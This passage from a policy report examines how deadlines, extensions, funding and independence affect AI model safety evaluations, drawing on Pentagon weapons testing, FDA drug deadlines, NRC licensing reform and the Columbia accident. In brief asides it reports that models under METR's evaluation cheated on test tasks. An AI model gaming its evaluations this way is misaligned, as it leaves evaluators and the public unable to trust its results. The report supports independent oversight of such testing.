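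That design would fix the government's powers but not the number of days for evaluation. A developer would know what it could be punished for and would have a reason to give the evaluator enough time. Under the October draft, the government could block a model only to prevent an imminent catastrophe, so it could not block one just because the evaluation was hurried.

### Stopping and extending the clock

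Lawmakers could also keep a deadline but pause it while the developer owes the evaluator information. The European Medicines Agency has 210 days to assess a new drug, and that period pauses while the company answers the agency's questions. The European Commission can also suspend its deadline for reviewing a merger when a company fails to supply information.

If METR had been entitled to 20 working days from 4 November 2025, when it first received GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, its deadline would have been 2 December, ignoring public holidays. METR sent OpenAI its questions on 5 November and received the most important answers on 10 November, three working days later. Excluding those three days would have moved the deadline to 5 December.

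A pause places almost no burden on a cooperative developer, which makes it the easiest of these rules to defend. But an evaluator could stop the clock by asking for records it did not need. The test plan should therefore list in advance the information the evaluator requires, and any later request should stop the clock only if someone other than the evaluator agrees that it matters. A pause also doesn't help an evaluator whose own tests break, as METR's did with GPT-5.6 Sol.

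For such cases the law could allow the evaluator one extension without having to justify it. Gottheimer's bill comes close to this, with 30 days and then 30 more. The developer could plan for a maximum of 60 days, and the evaluator could repair a broken test without first arguing for more time. But evaluators might take the extra month every time, so a sensible developer would treat 60 days as the real deadline. The extra 30 days may also be more than an evaluator needs to rerun a faulty test and less than it needs to build a new one.

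Any further extension could require the evaluator to state in writing the unanswered question, the test that would answer it, and the time and money needed. With GPT-5.6 Sol, METR could have pointed to the cheating that spoiled its estimate and asked for time to build cheat-proof tasks. An evaluator with no specific question would find an extension much harder to justify. Someone else must judge the reasons, or the evaluator could approve its own requests. The arbitration that Kalkar and colleagues propose for IVOs would work here if the arbitrators had to decide within a few days.

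| Rule | Longest wait the developer can plan for | What the evaluator gains | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default release at the deadline | The period set by law | Nothing | Rewards a slow developer |
| Clock that stops for missing data | That period plus the developer's own delays | The lost days | Evaluator could ask for needless records |
| One extension as of right | Both periods together | Time to repair a test | Evaluator may always use it |
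| Further extensions with written reasons | No limit unless the law caps them | Time matched to the problem | Needs a fast, expert reviewer |

Together, these rules might give the evaluator 30 days from receiving the final version, with the clock paused whenever the developer owed it information. The evaluator might then get one automatic extension of 30 days, followed by further periods of 15 days that a reviewer had to approve. That would replace the unreviewed veto with a series of decisions that a developer could challenge. The law would still have to specify whether the model would be released or held if the reviewer refused more time while an important question remained open.

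The test plan could similarly cap what the developer pays, and a pooled fund could pay for any testing beyond the cap. Extra tests would then not depend on the developer's willingness to pay. A smaller company would know the most it could have to pay for testing, though it would still need enough money to last until testing ended.

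## What the Pentagon's testing office finds and what it delays

Most of the proposed rules for extending an AI test are untried, but the US military has worked under a comparable rule for about four decades. Before the Pentagon may test a major weapon under combat conditions, the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, an official outside the weapon's programme, must approve the test plan and its funding. Full production has to wait until the tests are over. The abbreviation DOT&E is used for both the director and the office.

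### Why Congress created the office

The army, navy and air force used to judge their own weapons with little outside control. The Government Accountability Office (GAO) reviewed the development testing of six weapons worth $12 billion in 1978. In *Effectiveness of DOD Development Test and Evaluation* (1979), it blamed inadequate testing mainly on expense, difficulty, time and the belief that bad results might delay or endanger a programme. An AI developer with a launch date has much the same reasons to keep tests short.

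*Independent Weapons Testing Comes Under Fire, Again*, by the Project On Government Oversight (POGO), describes the campaign for a law creating an independent director of weapons testing. POGO is a watchdog group whose predecessor gave the press material on failed weapons, so it writes as a supporter. In 1983, GAO found that many new weapons had entered service "without having fully demonstrated their capabilities under representative combat conditions". The Pentagon's deputy inspector general told Congress that the department relied too heavily on contractors in testing. Senator David Pryor, an Arkansas Democrat, proposed the independent director. The chairman of the Senate Armed Services Committee opposed him, but the Senate approved the measure 91 to 5, and it became law on 24 September 1983.

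### From the test plan to full production

A weapon goes through two main kinds of testing. Developmental tests check whether it meets its specifications, and contractors and government laboratories do much of this work. Operational tests come later, when ordinary soldiers, sailors or pilots use the weapon under realistic combat conditions. The director's main powers concern operational tests.

The U.S. Code's *Operational test and evaluation of defense acquisition programs* bars operational testing of a major weapon until the director has approved the plan, including the projected funding, in writing. The director also decides how many units the Pentagon must buy for the tests. The services' own test agencies run the tests. The contractor's employees may not take part, except in jobs they would also do in combat, and computer simulation alone does not count as a test.

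After testing, the director reports on whether the testing was adequate and whether the weapon is effective and suitable for combat. The defence committees in Congress receive exactly the same report as the Secretary of Defense, along with any comments the Secretary adds. Until the committees have the report, the Pentagon may not make a final decision to go beyond "low-rate initial production", the early batches that supply units for testing.

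The director therefore decides whether the test plan is big enough, and the launch decision waits for the director's report. METR had neither advantage when it tested GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. The U.S. Code's *Title 10—Armed Forces* also gives the director access to all the Defense Department records needed for the work and allows the director to send observers to any operational test.

The weapon's own programme pays for the tests. Michael Gilmore, then director of the Pentagon's testing office, reviewed 78 programmes and found that operational testing averaged 0.65% of a weapon's total acquisition cost (Gilmore, in *Key Issues Causing Program Delays in Defense Acquisition*). Only seven programmes spent more than 1.5%. But the programme has to pay late in development, when its manager has little money left, and the tests can take up a large share of that year's budget.

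The director of the testing office cannot stop the Pentagon from buying or using a bad weapon. The law requires the director to report before full production, but the Secretary can approve production even if the report finds the weapon ineffective. The director can only make recommendations on overall testing budgets. The president can remove the director. An order in May 2025 cut the office's civilian staff from 118 to 30. If the Pentagon sends a weapon into use before the final production decision, the director must report to the Secretary and Congress as soon as practicable, but the weapon stays in use.

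The power to withhold a report can still be effective. According to POGO, the Navy's first operational test plan for the P-8A Poseidon, a submarine-hunting aircraft, would have checked whether it could fly a given distance with a given payload. The director rejected the plan because it did not test the hunt for submarines. GAO's *DOD Operational Testing* (2015) describes a later dispute over a second version of the aircraft, to which the Navy had postponed wide-area submarine search. The director told the Navy that he would not submit his report on the first version until they agreed on a test plan for the second. Without the report, the Navy could not move to full production. It agreed to a more rigorous plan and went ahead on schedule.

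### Three weapons

According to *After DOT&E* (Jones, 2025), the Army rushed the Sergeant York, a self-propelled anti-aircraft gun, into production after inadequate early tests. Jones repeats the famous story that the gun mistook a latrine's exhaust fans for enemy aircraft and fired at them. The testing office judged the weapon ineffective, and Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger cancelled it in August 1985, after the Army had spent about $1.8 billion. Jones cites the gun among the reasons Congress created the office, but Weinberger cancelled the gun two years after the law passed. The case is better evidence that a critical report can help end a program when the Secretary is willing to act on it. It also shows that finding problems late is expensive, since the Army was already buying the guns.

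The Bradley is an armoured infantry carrier. In the mid-1980s James Burton, an Air Force colonel at the Pentagon, pressed the Army to fire real weapons at Bradleys loaded for combat. Jones writes that these tests revealed fatal weaknesses that earlier, sanitised tests had hidden. According to POGO's *Congressional Watchdog Confirms Weapon Testing Benefits*, the results forced the Army to change the vehicle's armour and fire protection. Burton did not work for the testing director. An ordinary operational test might have missed the problem, because nobody fires live missiles at a vehicle with a crew inside. In 1986, Congress made realistic live-fire tests a separate condition for full production.

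The F-35 fighter shows that the rule can delay a decision for a long time, and that the delay may matter little. In 2012, the director found that the Pentagon's test ranges could not imitate current enemy air defences well enough. The F-35's managers agreed that they should test the aircraft against current threats but did not want to pay for better ranges. According to GAO, the Secretary provided about $491 million from outside the F-35 budget in September 2012, after a Pentagon study supported the director.

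Some of the threats still required a simulator, in which pilots flew virtual missions. Testers checked its accuracy by comparing real flights with the same missions in the simulator, according to the *Report on Test and Evaluation* (2024) by the Defense Science Board, which advises the Secretary. Formal operational tests began in December 2018, and the Pentagon expected to decide on full production about a year later. But the simulator was not ready. Pilots did not finish the virtual missions until September 2023, and the Pentagon approved full production in March 2024.

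Lockheed Martin kept building F-35s during the wait and had delivered more than 900 by the time of the approval, all under "low-rate" production. Any fault that the last tests exposed would already have been in those aircraft.

Other programmes have also kept buying while the full-production decision was delayed. DOT&E's *Reasons Behind Program Delays* (2014) shows that the decision for the Reaper drone slipped by more than seven years without affecting deliveries. For one class of amphibious ship, the Pentagon delayed the decision by nearly three years and finally cancelled it after buying every ship in the class. When the Patriot missile did not meet all its main requirements in a 2002 test, the Army put off full production but kept buying missiles in two-year lots. POGO wants Congress to require operational testing before any production starts, which would prevent this but leave the testers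 without production models to test.

Between 1984 and 2006, evaluators judged 36 of 136 systems unsuitable, for example because they were too unreliable or too hard to maintain in the field (Lo, Balaban and colleagues, *Cost of Unsuitability*). Whether testers find a fault can depend on how they analyse the results. DOT&E's *FY 2014 Annual Report* describes a targeting system for Navy helicopters that seemed to meet its requirements when analysts averaged all the results, but a more detailed analysis showed that it clearly failed under one set of conditions. An AI model's average score can hide a dangerous weakness in the same way.

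### Why programmes run late

According to POGO, the defence industry's main complaint is that independent testing makes weapons late and expensive. Members of Congress tried to abolish the office in the mid-1990s on similar grounds. In March 2011 the Institute for Defense Analyses, a nonprofit research centre that works for the Pentagon, reviewed 41 programmes with significant delays. DOT&E's *Testing Doesn't Cost* (2011) summarises the results.

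The analysts sorted the causes of each delay into five groups:

- manufacturing and development problems;
- funding, scheduling or management problems;
- faults that developmental tests exposed;
- faults that operational tests exposed;
- problems in running a test, such as a missing target or a broken instrument.

They counted 89 causes of delay across the 41 programmes. Six programmes had trouble running a test, but this was not the main cause of delay in any of them. About two-thirds of the 41 had performance problems in developmental tests, and more than half of those had further problems in operational tests. Gilmore's office later enlarged the sample twice.

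| Review | Programmes | Faults exposed by tests | Trouble running tests | Delayed by tests alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2011 | 41 | About two-thirds, in developmental tests | 6 | None |
| December 2011 | 67 | 56 | 8 | 1 |
| August 2014 | 115 | 87 | 26 | None |

From these figures, DOT&E concluded that fixing faults, rather than testing, delays programmes. For example, operational tests on a new version of the Hawkeye radar aircraft found that a Navy system for sharing radar data created many more duplicate aircraft tracks than before. The Navy put off full production until engineers could find and fix the causes.

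But if the Navy had not run the test, it would have fielded the system sooner, with the fault. In that sense testing does delay programmes, though the delay may be well worth it. An AI developer who must retrain a model after a bad test result loses the same amount of time whether people blame the test or the model.

The category for trouble running tests is also narrow. It covers problems such as an unavailable ship or faulty instruments, but does not clearly include the normal length of a test, the time a programme spends negotiating its plan, or extra tests that the director demanded. In 2011, DOT&E said that coordinating an update to a master test plan, which sets out a programme's tests and resources, took about six months on average. The reviews therefore provide little evidence about delays caused by the director's own use of power.

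The counts also depended on judgement. In December 2011, Gilmore described only one programme as late solely because of a test, an Army command system whose test unit had gone overseas. The 2014 table lists a second cause of delay for that system, which reduced the number of programmes delayed by testing alone to zero.

Gilmore's annual report also overstates a statistical result when it says that faults found in testing significantly affect the length of a delay. The report treats p-values below 0.10 as the clearest sign of an effect. A p-value is the chance of seeing an effect at least as large as the one observed if the factor made no difference. The p-value was 0.001 for manufacturing and development problems, 0.11 for faults found in operational tests, and more than 0.30 for faults found in developmental tests. It was also more than 0.30 for trouble running tests, but that doesn't prove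 that such trouble had no effect, especially with only 26 cases.

The reviews' largest weakness is that they included almost only late programmes. Tests had exposed faults in 76% of the late programmes in the 2014 sample. If the rate were the same among programmes that finished on time, it would not help explain why programmes run late. The analysts also did not compare weapons that needed the director's approval with similar weapons that did not, so nobody can say how many months the office adds or how many failures it prevents.

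DOT&E also had a stake in the answer. Inside Defense noted that the 2014 study could help the office's supporters in an expected fight in Congress over its independence. A separate 2011 study is better evidence because the Pentagon's chief buyer, whose staff had complained about testers, commissioned it. Based on interviews with senior officials, it found no significant evidence that testers typically add unplanned requirements, cost or delay, but it did find that programmes often lacked the spare money and flexible contracts to deal with what tests discovered.

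### Disputes over how much to test

Congress asked GAO to examine disputes between the director and the services, which the reviews of delays had largely left out. GAO's 2015 review covered the 454 programmes under the director's oversight from 2010 to 2014. Military officials told GAO that 42 of these programmes, about 9%, had significant disputes with the director. GAO then studied ten of the most serious cases in depth.

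The 42 cases are a fairly hard test for the office because the people with the most reason to complain chose them. GAO found that the director had raised valid and substantive concerns in all ten disputes. Seven disputes had limited effects on cost or schedule, and three had, or might have, considerable effects.

| Weapon | What the director wanted | Possible or actual cost |
|---|---|---|
| F-35 fighter | Better test ranges | About $491 million, from outside the programme |
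| New version of the DDG-51 destroyer | An uncrewed ship as a target for live missiles | $320–470 million, of which about $230 million might be recoverable |
| First Ford-class aircraft carrier | An underwater explosion near the ship before its first deployment | 1–6 months' delay |

The carrier dispute shows that a service can go back on an agreed plan. In 2007 the Navy and the director agreed to carry out the explosion test on the first ship. In 2011 the Navy decided to wait for the second ship, which would delay the test by five to seven years and make weaknesses in the design harder to fix. The director had no power to settle the matter, and the two sides were still arguing in 2015. Jones writes that Congress eventually required the test.

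The services told GAO that the director sometimes asked for more testing than was necessary and ignored the limits on their resources. They also complained that approvals were slow and that senior officials in the testing office rejected plans their own staff had accepted. Jones reports that programme managers call the process a "black box" and complain of being asked for tests that nobody mentioned at the start. These complaints are compatible with GAO's findings, since the director can be right to ask for a test and still take too long to say what it should involve.

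The director approved 620 test documents in five years and formally rejected 14. Programmes negotiate their plans with the director's staff before submitting them, so the power to reject them probably has most of its effect before anyone uses it. One of the ten disputes made a requirement easier to meet. The director doubted that a new Air Force radar could average 720 hours between critical failures, or that anyone could test whether it did. The Air Force lowered the figure to 495 hours, which still met its needs.

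GAO warned that its ten cases do not represent all disputes. It also had no comparison group of weapons without a testing director, so it could measure what the disputes cost but not the office's overall value.

### Weapons that contain AI

The Pentagon's procedure suits a weapon that changes little between testing and production. Software changes faster, and an AI system may change whenever it learns from new data. The Defense Science Board concluded in August 2024 that testing tied to a few programme milestones would not work for such systems.

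The board gave three examples. A system that recognises enemy tanks may need few updates, because the tanks and its own sensors change slowly, so human testers can check each new version. A system that suppresses roadside bombs may need a new version within days or hours because the enemy keeps adapting, so automated tests would have to do most of the checking, with a person reviewing the overall results. Electronic warfare systems that adapt to each other in real time leave no time for human review, so before deployment testers would have to check the limits on what such a system can take in and do. The system should also warn its operators when it meets data unlike its training data.

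The board therefore called for continuous testing. Testers would start gathering evidence during research, before a formal weapons programme existed, and continue after soldiers received the system. The Pentagon would collect data from training and operations in a central repository and use automated tests to cover far more situations than people could stage. The board also suggested separating safety-critical software from the rest, so that programmes could update the rest quickly while testing the safety-critical part more intensively.

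The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (February 2025) gives developmental testers more detailed advice. It states that traditional comprehensive testing is no longer feasible for many AI components because their outputs are hard to predict, small changes in the input can change the answer, and the number of possible situations is enormous. Frequent new versions also make it harder to generalize from one test. The guidebook tells test teams to join development early, make sure each requirement can be tested, and use formal methods, which apply mathematical proof to a system's behaviour, alongside physical tests. It leaves much of the discussion of generative AI, the kind behind ChatGPT and Claude, to later editions.

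Continuous testing leaves open who can require more tests. The Defense Science Board considered merging the Pentagon's testing offices but advised against it, partly to keep the director's judgement independent of weapons developers.

In 2025 the Senate proposed a different change, an alternative pathway that would at first cover only software-heavy programmes. According to Jones, who supports the idea, the government would own the test data and the director would have open access to it throughout development. In exchange, the director would lose the power to approve plans in advance. The director's position would then be much like that of METR's team inside Anthropic, with more access but less control. A small staff would also struggle to follow many programmes continuously. DOT&E still lists approving operational test plans among its duties.

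Advance approval and continuous testing could work together. The director could approve a standing plan that set the automated tests for every update, the kinds of change that would require a new field test, and the money for both. Routine updates would then need no separate approval, but a change in what the system was allowed to do, such as letting it choose its own targets, would go back to the director.

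### A buyer's power and a regulator's

The weapons law mainly restrains the government as a buyer. It bars the Secretary of Defense from ordering full production until the tests are finished, so a contractor with no other permitted customer has to wait. A frontier AI developer has millions of customers and could release a model even if no government agency bought it. To delay an AI company in the same way, Congress would need to restrict it directly, as the MONITOR Act would by requiring approval before release.

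Paying for tests is also simpler when the government is the customer. When the director approves a larger budget, the money comes from what Congress has already provided for the weapon. A regulator would have to charge a private company or draw on a fund. Still, as a rough guide to scale, the 0.65% average would come to $6.5 million for a model that cost $1 billion to develop.

The timelines of weapons testing are harder to apply to AI. Six months spent coordinating a revised test plan is a small part of a fighter's development, but some AI developers now release major models less than six months apart. An AI testing authority would need to approve much of its test plan before the final version of a model existed.

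Government purchases of AI are the easiest place to copy the Pentagon's rule. An agency could go beyond the purchasing condition in OpenAI's blueprint and refuse to deploy a model widely until an official outside the purchasing office had approved the test plan and its funding and had reported to Congress. This would not hold back the model's public release.

Low-rate production also has an AI counterpart in limited release. In April 2026, for example, Anthropic gave Mythos Preview only to selected organisations. Evaluators can learn from real use before most of the public has access. Given the experience with the F-35, a law that allowed limited release should cap the number of users and set an expiry date, because a company can add users to a model far faster than Lockheed Martin can build fighters.

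## What happens to safety reviews under deadlines and cost limits

The Pentagon's rule makes full production wait for the tests, but in other fields the review has to fit a date or a budget. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has had deadlines for reviewing new drugs since 1992, and President Trump ordered deadlines and fee caps for nuclear licensing in 2025. NASA was working towards a fixed launch date when it lost the space shuttle Columbia in 2003. Researchers have been able to compare hundreds of drug approvals, while the evidence from Columbia comes from an investigation of a single accident, and the nuclear rules are too new to have produced results.

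### Drug deadlines since 1992

Until 1992 the FDA faced no time limit on reviewing a new drug, and its critics complained more about its slowness than its rejections. Under that year's Prescription Drug User Fee Act, drug companies paid fees that the FDA used to hire staff, and in return the FDA agreed to work to a timetable. Average review times fell from 33 months in 1991 to 19 months in 2001, according to KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress*.

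*The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion* (Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues, 2012) describes the FDA's deadlines for reviewing drug applications. After a company submits its application, the FDA has six months to review a "priority" drug, one that offers a significant advance over existing treatments. It had 12 months for other drugs until 1997, when Congress cut this to ten. Each year it must meet the deadline for nine drugs in ten or risk losing tens of millions of dollars in fees, which pay for its staff. A late drug stays off the market, so missing the deadline does not release it by default. But finishing a late review no longer helps the FDA meet its yearly target, so the agency has less reason to hurry.

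The deadlines clearly affected the timing of FDA drug approvals. Carpenter and colleagues studied 1,034 drugs approved between 1950 and 2008 and estimated, month by month, the chance that the FDA would approve a drug still under review. For priority drugs under the six-month deadline, that chance was eight times as high in the sixth month as in the fourth. By the eighth month it had fallen to about a twelfth of its peak. No such peak existed before 1992. For other drugs, a peak appeared at 12 months and moved to ten when the deadline did, so the pattern is hard to explain by anything except the deadline.

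It is harder to tell whether the rush harmed patients. In a March 2008 study in the *New England Journal of Medicine*, the Harvard political scientist Daniel Carpenter, with Zucker and Avorn, compared drugs that the FDA had approved in the last two months before a deadline with all other approvals since the deadlines began. Of the drugs approved near a deadline, 14% later left the market for safety reasons or received a new "black-box" warning, the FDA's strongest label warning, compared with 3% of the others.

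The FDA replied that it could not reproduce the numbers. Douglas Throckmorton, one of its deputy directors, said the agency approved the vast majority of new drugs at or just before the deadline (Fierce Pharma, *On-deadline drug data disputed*). Carpenter then published a 151-page memo and his raw data. He admitted leaving out four or five black-box warnings but said the FDA had missed "a whole bunch" (KFF Health News, *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines*). In the corrected figures, 15% of 88 drugs approved near a deadline had serious problems, compared with 5% of 226 others (Fierce Pharma, *Study reaffirms safety flags for last-minute meds*).

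Those percentages represent about 13 drugs in one group and 11 in the other, so even a few missing warnings matter. The rate near the deadline fell from nearly five times the rate for other drugs to three times, although Carpenter had also added newer data. The 88 drugs are only 28% of the total, which doesn't fit Throckmorton's "vast majority", so the two sides were probably classifying approvals differently.

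The 2012 paper went further, covering 337 drugs and controlling for the disease, the year, the drug's priority status, the number of existing treatments and the company's experience. It reports the results as odds ratios.

| Later event | Odds for drugs approved near a deadline, compared with others | Statistically significant |
|---|---|---|
| New black-box warning | 3.27 times | Yes |
| Withdrawal for safety reasons | 6.92 times | Yes |
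| Company discontinued a dosage form | 1.54 times | No |

If 5% of other drugs later received a black-box warning, an odds ratio of 3.27 would mean that about 15% of drugs approved near a deadline received one. Safety withdrawals are rare, so a few cases could change the withdrawal figure a great deal.

The later warnings may reflect the drugs rather than the rush, because reviewers may approve straightforward drugs early and still be arguing over worrying ones when the deadline arrives. Carpenter and colleagues partly tested this by comparing the drugs with others that the FDA had approved at a similar stage of review before the deadlines existed, and the result held. In *Time Enough for Safety*, FDA economists Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli objected that Carpenter and colleagues' paper omitted obvious confounding variables and that its data contained several clear errors. The evidence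 that deadlines bunch decisions is therefore much stronger than the evidence that they make drugs less safe.

Carpenter and colleagues acknowledge that the deadlines may have done more good than harm, even if the safety effect is real. The comparison leaves out the benefit to patients who got a useful drug a year earlier.

Based on records of the FDA's advisory committees, Carpenter and colleagues think deadlines may rush the last stage of a review, when officials settle the wording of the label and the plan for managing risks. Reviewers might know about a danger and still have too little time to work out how to warn doctors about it.

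They also describe the agency's incentives. Anyone can see a missed deadline, and the agency would quickly lose fees. A bad approval may take years to come to light, if it ever does, and is hard to trace to a hurried review. An agency weighing these risks will tend to protect its timetable. The FDA began to follow the deadlines less strictly in spring 2008.

### Nuclear licensing since 2025

The FDA received money for more reviewers along with its deadlines, but the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses American reactors, must now meet deadlines while losing staff.

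*Ordering the Reform of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, an executive order Trump signed on 23 May 2025, directed the NRC to decide on a new reactor within 18 months at most and on the continued operation of an existing one within a year at most. The NRC must set shorter limits where it can. It may pause these deadlines only for "applicant failure", and they must give a "reasonably diligent applicant" enough time to complete the process. The NRC already had review schedules, but they were not binding.

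The order would enforce the deadlines by capping the fees the NRC can recover. The NRC charges applicants by the hour, and the White House argued that long reviews therefore maximised its income while holding back nuclear power. If a cap covered 10,000 hours and reviewers then found a problem that needed 2,000 more, the NRC would have to find the money elsewhere or stop investigating. The order names no other source of funding. A pooled fund for extra AI tests would avoid this, as long as it had money left.

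Supporters think the old system wasted time on trivial matters. At the signing, Joe Dominguez, chief executive of Constellation, the largest operator of American nuclear plants, complained of "answering silly questions, not the important ones" (NBC Los Angeles' *Trump signs orders to overhaul Nuclear Regulatory Commission, speed reactor deployment*). The White House pointed out that only two reactors authorised since 1978 had entered commercial operation, compared with 133 authorised between 1954 and 1978. Those figures don't show how much the NRC was to blame, because nuclear plants are also slow and expensive to build, and the industry struggled for years against cheap natural gas.

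In March 2026 the NRC approved Part 53, a new optional licensing route for advanced reactors and one of several final rules it issued that year. Congress had asked for new licensing processes in 2019 (Broadband Breakfast, *Nuclear Regulatory Commission Overhauls Licensing Framework*, 2026), so the executive order was not the only cause. But the final text leaves out a proposed duty to keep the public's radiation doses "as low as is reasonably achievable", a standard the order had told the NRC to reconsider. Campbell (2026), in *Navigating Nuclear*, thinks the omission could signal the agency's wider approach. The NRC said its general radiation rules were sufficient.

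A Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) rule of 22 October lets companies reuse test data from reactors that the Energy and Defense Departments have tested. Applicants must identify any difference in design, site or hazards that could affect safety, according to ExecutiveGov's *NRC Finalizes Rule on DOE, DOW Reactor Demonstration Data*. Critics, including the Union of Concerned Scientists, feared that the rule could bypass independent civilian oversight because some military data might be secret. The NRC replied that it would still conduct its own reviews, and it added a clause saying that the safety standards had not changed (FedScoop's *NRC finalizes rule allowing commercial reactor license applicants to reuse DOE, DOD*).

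Another rule limits contested hearings, in which members of the public can challenge a licence. The most complex must finish within 18 months, others within 12, and the simplest within six. Hearings will now start soon after the NRC accepts a challenge, without waiting for its staff to complete their technical review. Challengers may therefore have to argue their case before they can read the staff's conclusions. The NRC's general counsel, Matt Pociask, said that hearings will never be the main source of delay (The Vanguard USA's *NRC sets six-month limit for some contested hearings* (2026)). The rule also ends the staff's practice of providing a file of documents for hearings. National Law Review's *Navigating Nuclear* (2026) reports that, after public comment, the NRC dropped a plan to limit representation by non-lawyers.

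None of these rules sets the fee caps, although the order gave the NRC until 23 November 2026 to finish rewriting its regulations.

NRC commissioner Bradley Crowell is worried about the staff who will have to meet the deadlines. "The people that we've lost are the very senior, most experienced folks," he told a congressional hearing in May, according to FedScoop. The White House's 2027 budget proposal would cut nearly 200 more full-time staff, but the order allows the teams that license new reactors to grow, so the losses may fall elsewhere in the agency.

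Nobody can yet say whether the reform has made reactors more or less safe. The hearing rule covers only cases opened on or after 3 December 2026, so a hearing that used its full 18 months could not finish before June 2028. Serious reactor accidents are also rare, so a comparison like Carpenter's might take decades. Even then, the effect of the deadlines would be hard to isolate, because the same order cut staff and reopened the radiation standards. So far the reform shows only what an agency changes first when its time is limited. The NRC has moved hearings earlier, cut paperwork and accepted more evidence from others. It says applicants must still meet the same safety requirements.

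### Columbia's schedule

On 16 January 2003 a piece of insulating foam broke off Columbia's fuel tank during launch and hit the left wing. The shuttle broke up during re-entry on 1 February, killing its seven astronauts. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board (2003) concluded that NASA's organisation and culture had as much to do with the accident as the foam.

NASA had committed to launching Node 2, a section of the International Space Station, on 19 February 2004, and it gave employees a screensaver that counted down to the date. By December 2002 the schedule had no slack left, and a slide from a meeting that month listed reducing the scope of testing as one way to recover time. Workers skipped or postponed some tests that NASA had earlier called requirements. Managers still expected to be one or two months late.

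Foam from the same part of the tank had hit a booster rocket in October 2002. Shuttle managers had always classed such losses as an "in-flight anomaly", but this time they chose a less serious category and set a due date after the next launch. The board found that schedule pressure and shrinking resources had gradually led managers to miss signs of danger. According to Cowing (2003), in *NASA Responds to the Columbia Accident Report*, the board's chairman, Admiral Harold Gehman, said that every manager had denied any schedule pressure, while the workers reported a lot of it.

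While Columbia was in orbit, engineers studying the damage asked for pictures of the wing, and managers refused. The engineers then had to prove that the shuttle was in danger without pictures that might have shown it. They relied partly on a computer model built for debris about 400 times smaller. The accident investigation board wrote that NASA had reversed the burden of proof, since an organisation doing something this risky should have to show that the activity is safe.

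NASA's safety staff could have objected, but the board found that they were largely silent. Most of their money came from the shuttle programme. After the Challenger accident in 1986, a commission called for an independent safety office, and in 1990 congressional auditors urged NASA to fund its safety offices centrally. NASA had not done so by 2003.

The Columbia Accident Investigation Board therefore proposed an independent technical authority that would own the shuttle's technical requirements and be the only body able to grant waivers from them. It would also decide what counted as an anomaly and check independently that each shuttle was ready to launch. NASA headquarters would fund it directly, and it would have no responsibility for schedule or cost. "The programme should not be deciding its own margins," said Stephen Turcotte, a board member, as Warwick reported for Flightglobal. The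 board's *Recommendations* still called deadlines an important management tool, provided that managers regularly checked whether the extra risk of meeting them was acceptable.

The board took the idea partly from the US Navy, whose nuclear propulsion programme had run for more than 5,500 reactor-years without a reactor accident. It also admired the Aerospace Corporation, a nonprofit that checks Air Force rockets before launch. Those rockets failed 2.9% of the time, compared with 14.6% for commercial ones. The difference suggests that independent checks may help, but the two groups of rockets may have differed in many other ways, and the board had picked these organisations because they were successful.

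An inquiry of this kind can trace a warning from person to person and find where it stopped, which Carpenter's statistics can't do. But it can't measure how much schedule pressure raises the risk of an accident. Shuttles had survived foam strikes for 22 years, and the board did not compare flights under heavy schedule pressure with flights under little.

NASA followed the advice in part. It took technical requirements out of the shuttle managers' direct control by placing an Independent Technical Authority in its chief engineer's office. The task group that checked NASA's progress thought this met the intent of the recommendation, according to its report on SpaceRef. NASA also created an Engineering and Safety Center to do independent testing and analysis. But seven members of the task group thought NASA had missed opportunities to deal with its deeper organisational problems. They wrote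 their criticisms, also on SpaceRef, before the shuttles flew again and released them in August 2005.

Foam nearly struck the shuttle Discovery in July 2005. Before Discovery's next flight, NASA delivered a redesigned fuel tank to the launch site without finishing its safety tests, according to *NASA Propelled by Schedule Pressure, Report Says*. Managers insisted that they would delay the launch if the tests went badly. NASA had created a technical authority, which gave someone other than these managers power over waivers but did not remove the schedule pressure.

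### A review that lasts weeks

An AI evaluation is far shorter than a drug or reactor review, so the size of Carpenter's effects can't carry over. Nobody knows whether the last two days of a 20-day test are like the last two months of a ten-month drug review. The incentive behind the bunching probably carries over, because the public can see when an evaluator runs late, while an ability the evaluator missed may not surface for months.

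If rushing does the most harm in the last stage, an AI test plan should set aside time for that stage. An evaluator with 20 working days could finish the main tests by day 15 and keep the last five for repeating doubtful results, checking safeguards and writing warnings. A serious surprise in those five days should be grounds for an extension. METR had only two days between hearing of a possible bug in GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and sending OpenAI its preliminary report.

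An agency also needs enough money to meet its review deadlines. CAISI has a small budget and no fee income, so it would be in a weaker position than the FDA was after 1992, and under default release, models would be released whenever its reviews ran late. Under a fee cap like the NRC's, the agency would keep its power to refuse but lose the income to pay for the work.

Columbia's mission lasted 16 days, so its engineers had about as long as METR usually gets for an evaluation. Besides being short of time, they had to ask for evidence from managers who were responsible for the schedule. An AI evaluator who needs another checkpoint or a set of internal logs should be able to appeal to someone with no stake in the launch date. That person or the evaluator should also decide whether a strange result counts as a fault. METR decided for itself which of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's runs were cheating, and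 that decision should not pass to the developer.

The NRC's rule on reusing test data could save AI evaluators time. A developer could submit results from an earlier version of a model with a full list of changes, and evaluators could concentrate on those. This would work less well than it does for reactors. An engineer can usually say how a new cooling system differs from the old one, but a little extra training can change a model's behaviour in ways its developer doesn't expect.

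A shorter review is also easier to defend when a mistake is easy to undo. A company can withdraw a model within hours if it runs on the company's own servers, whereas patients may have taken a drug for years before its dangers emerge. That argument does not hold for models whose weights anyone can download, or for a model that has already helped someone build a weapon.

Carpenter could test the effect of deadlines because the FDA's approval dates and later warnings were available. No comparable record exists for AI, and many developers do not disclose how long outside evaluators had to test a model. An evaluation authority could publish when evaluators received each model, their deadline, when they finished and what went wrong later. Even then, if five developers each released four major models a year, it would take nearly 16 years to collect as many cases as the 314 drugs in Carpenter's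 corrected comparison. Until then, an authority would have to learn from near misses, such as a dangerous ability found the week after a hurried test.

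## Whether findings change with who chooses and pays the evaluator

Even with enough time, an evaluator may go easy on the company that hired it. Developers choose most of their outside evaluators today, and under the July version of the FRONTIER Act they would choose among licensed IVOs. Nobody has measured how this affects AI test results, but economists have tested the same question in an experiment with pollution auditors, and there are several less clear-cut examples from finance and aviation.

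### Pollution audits in Gujarat

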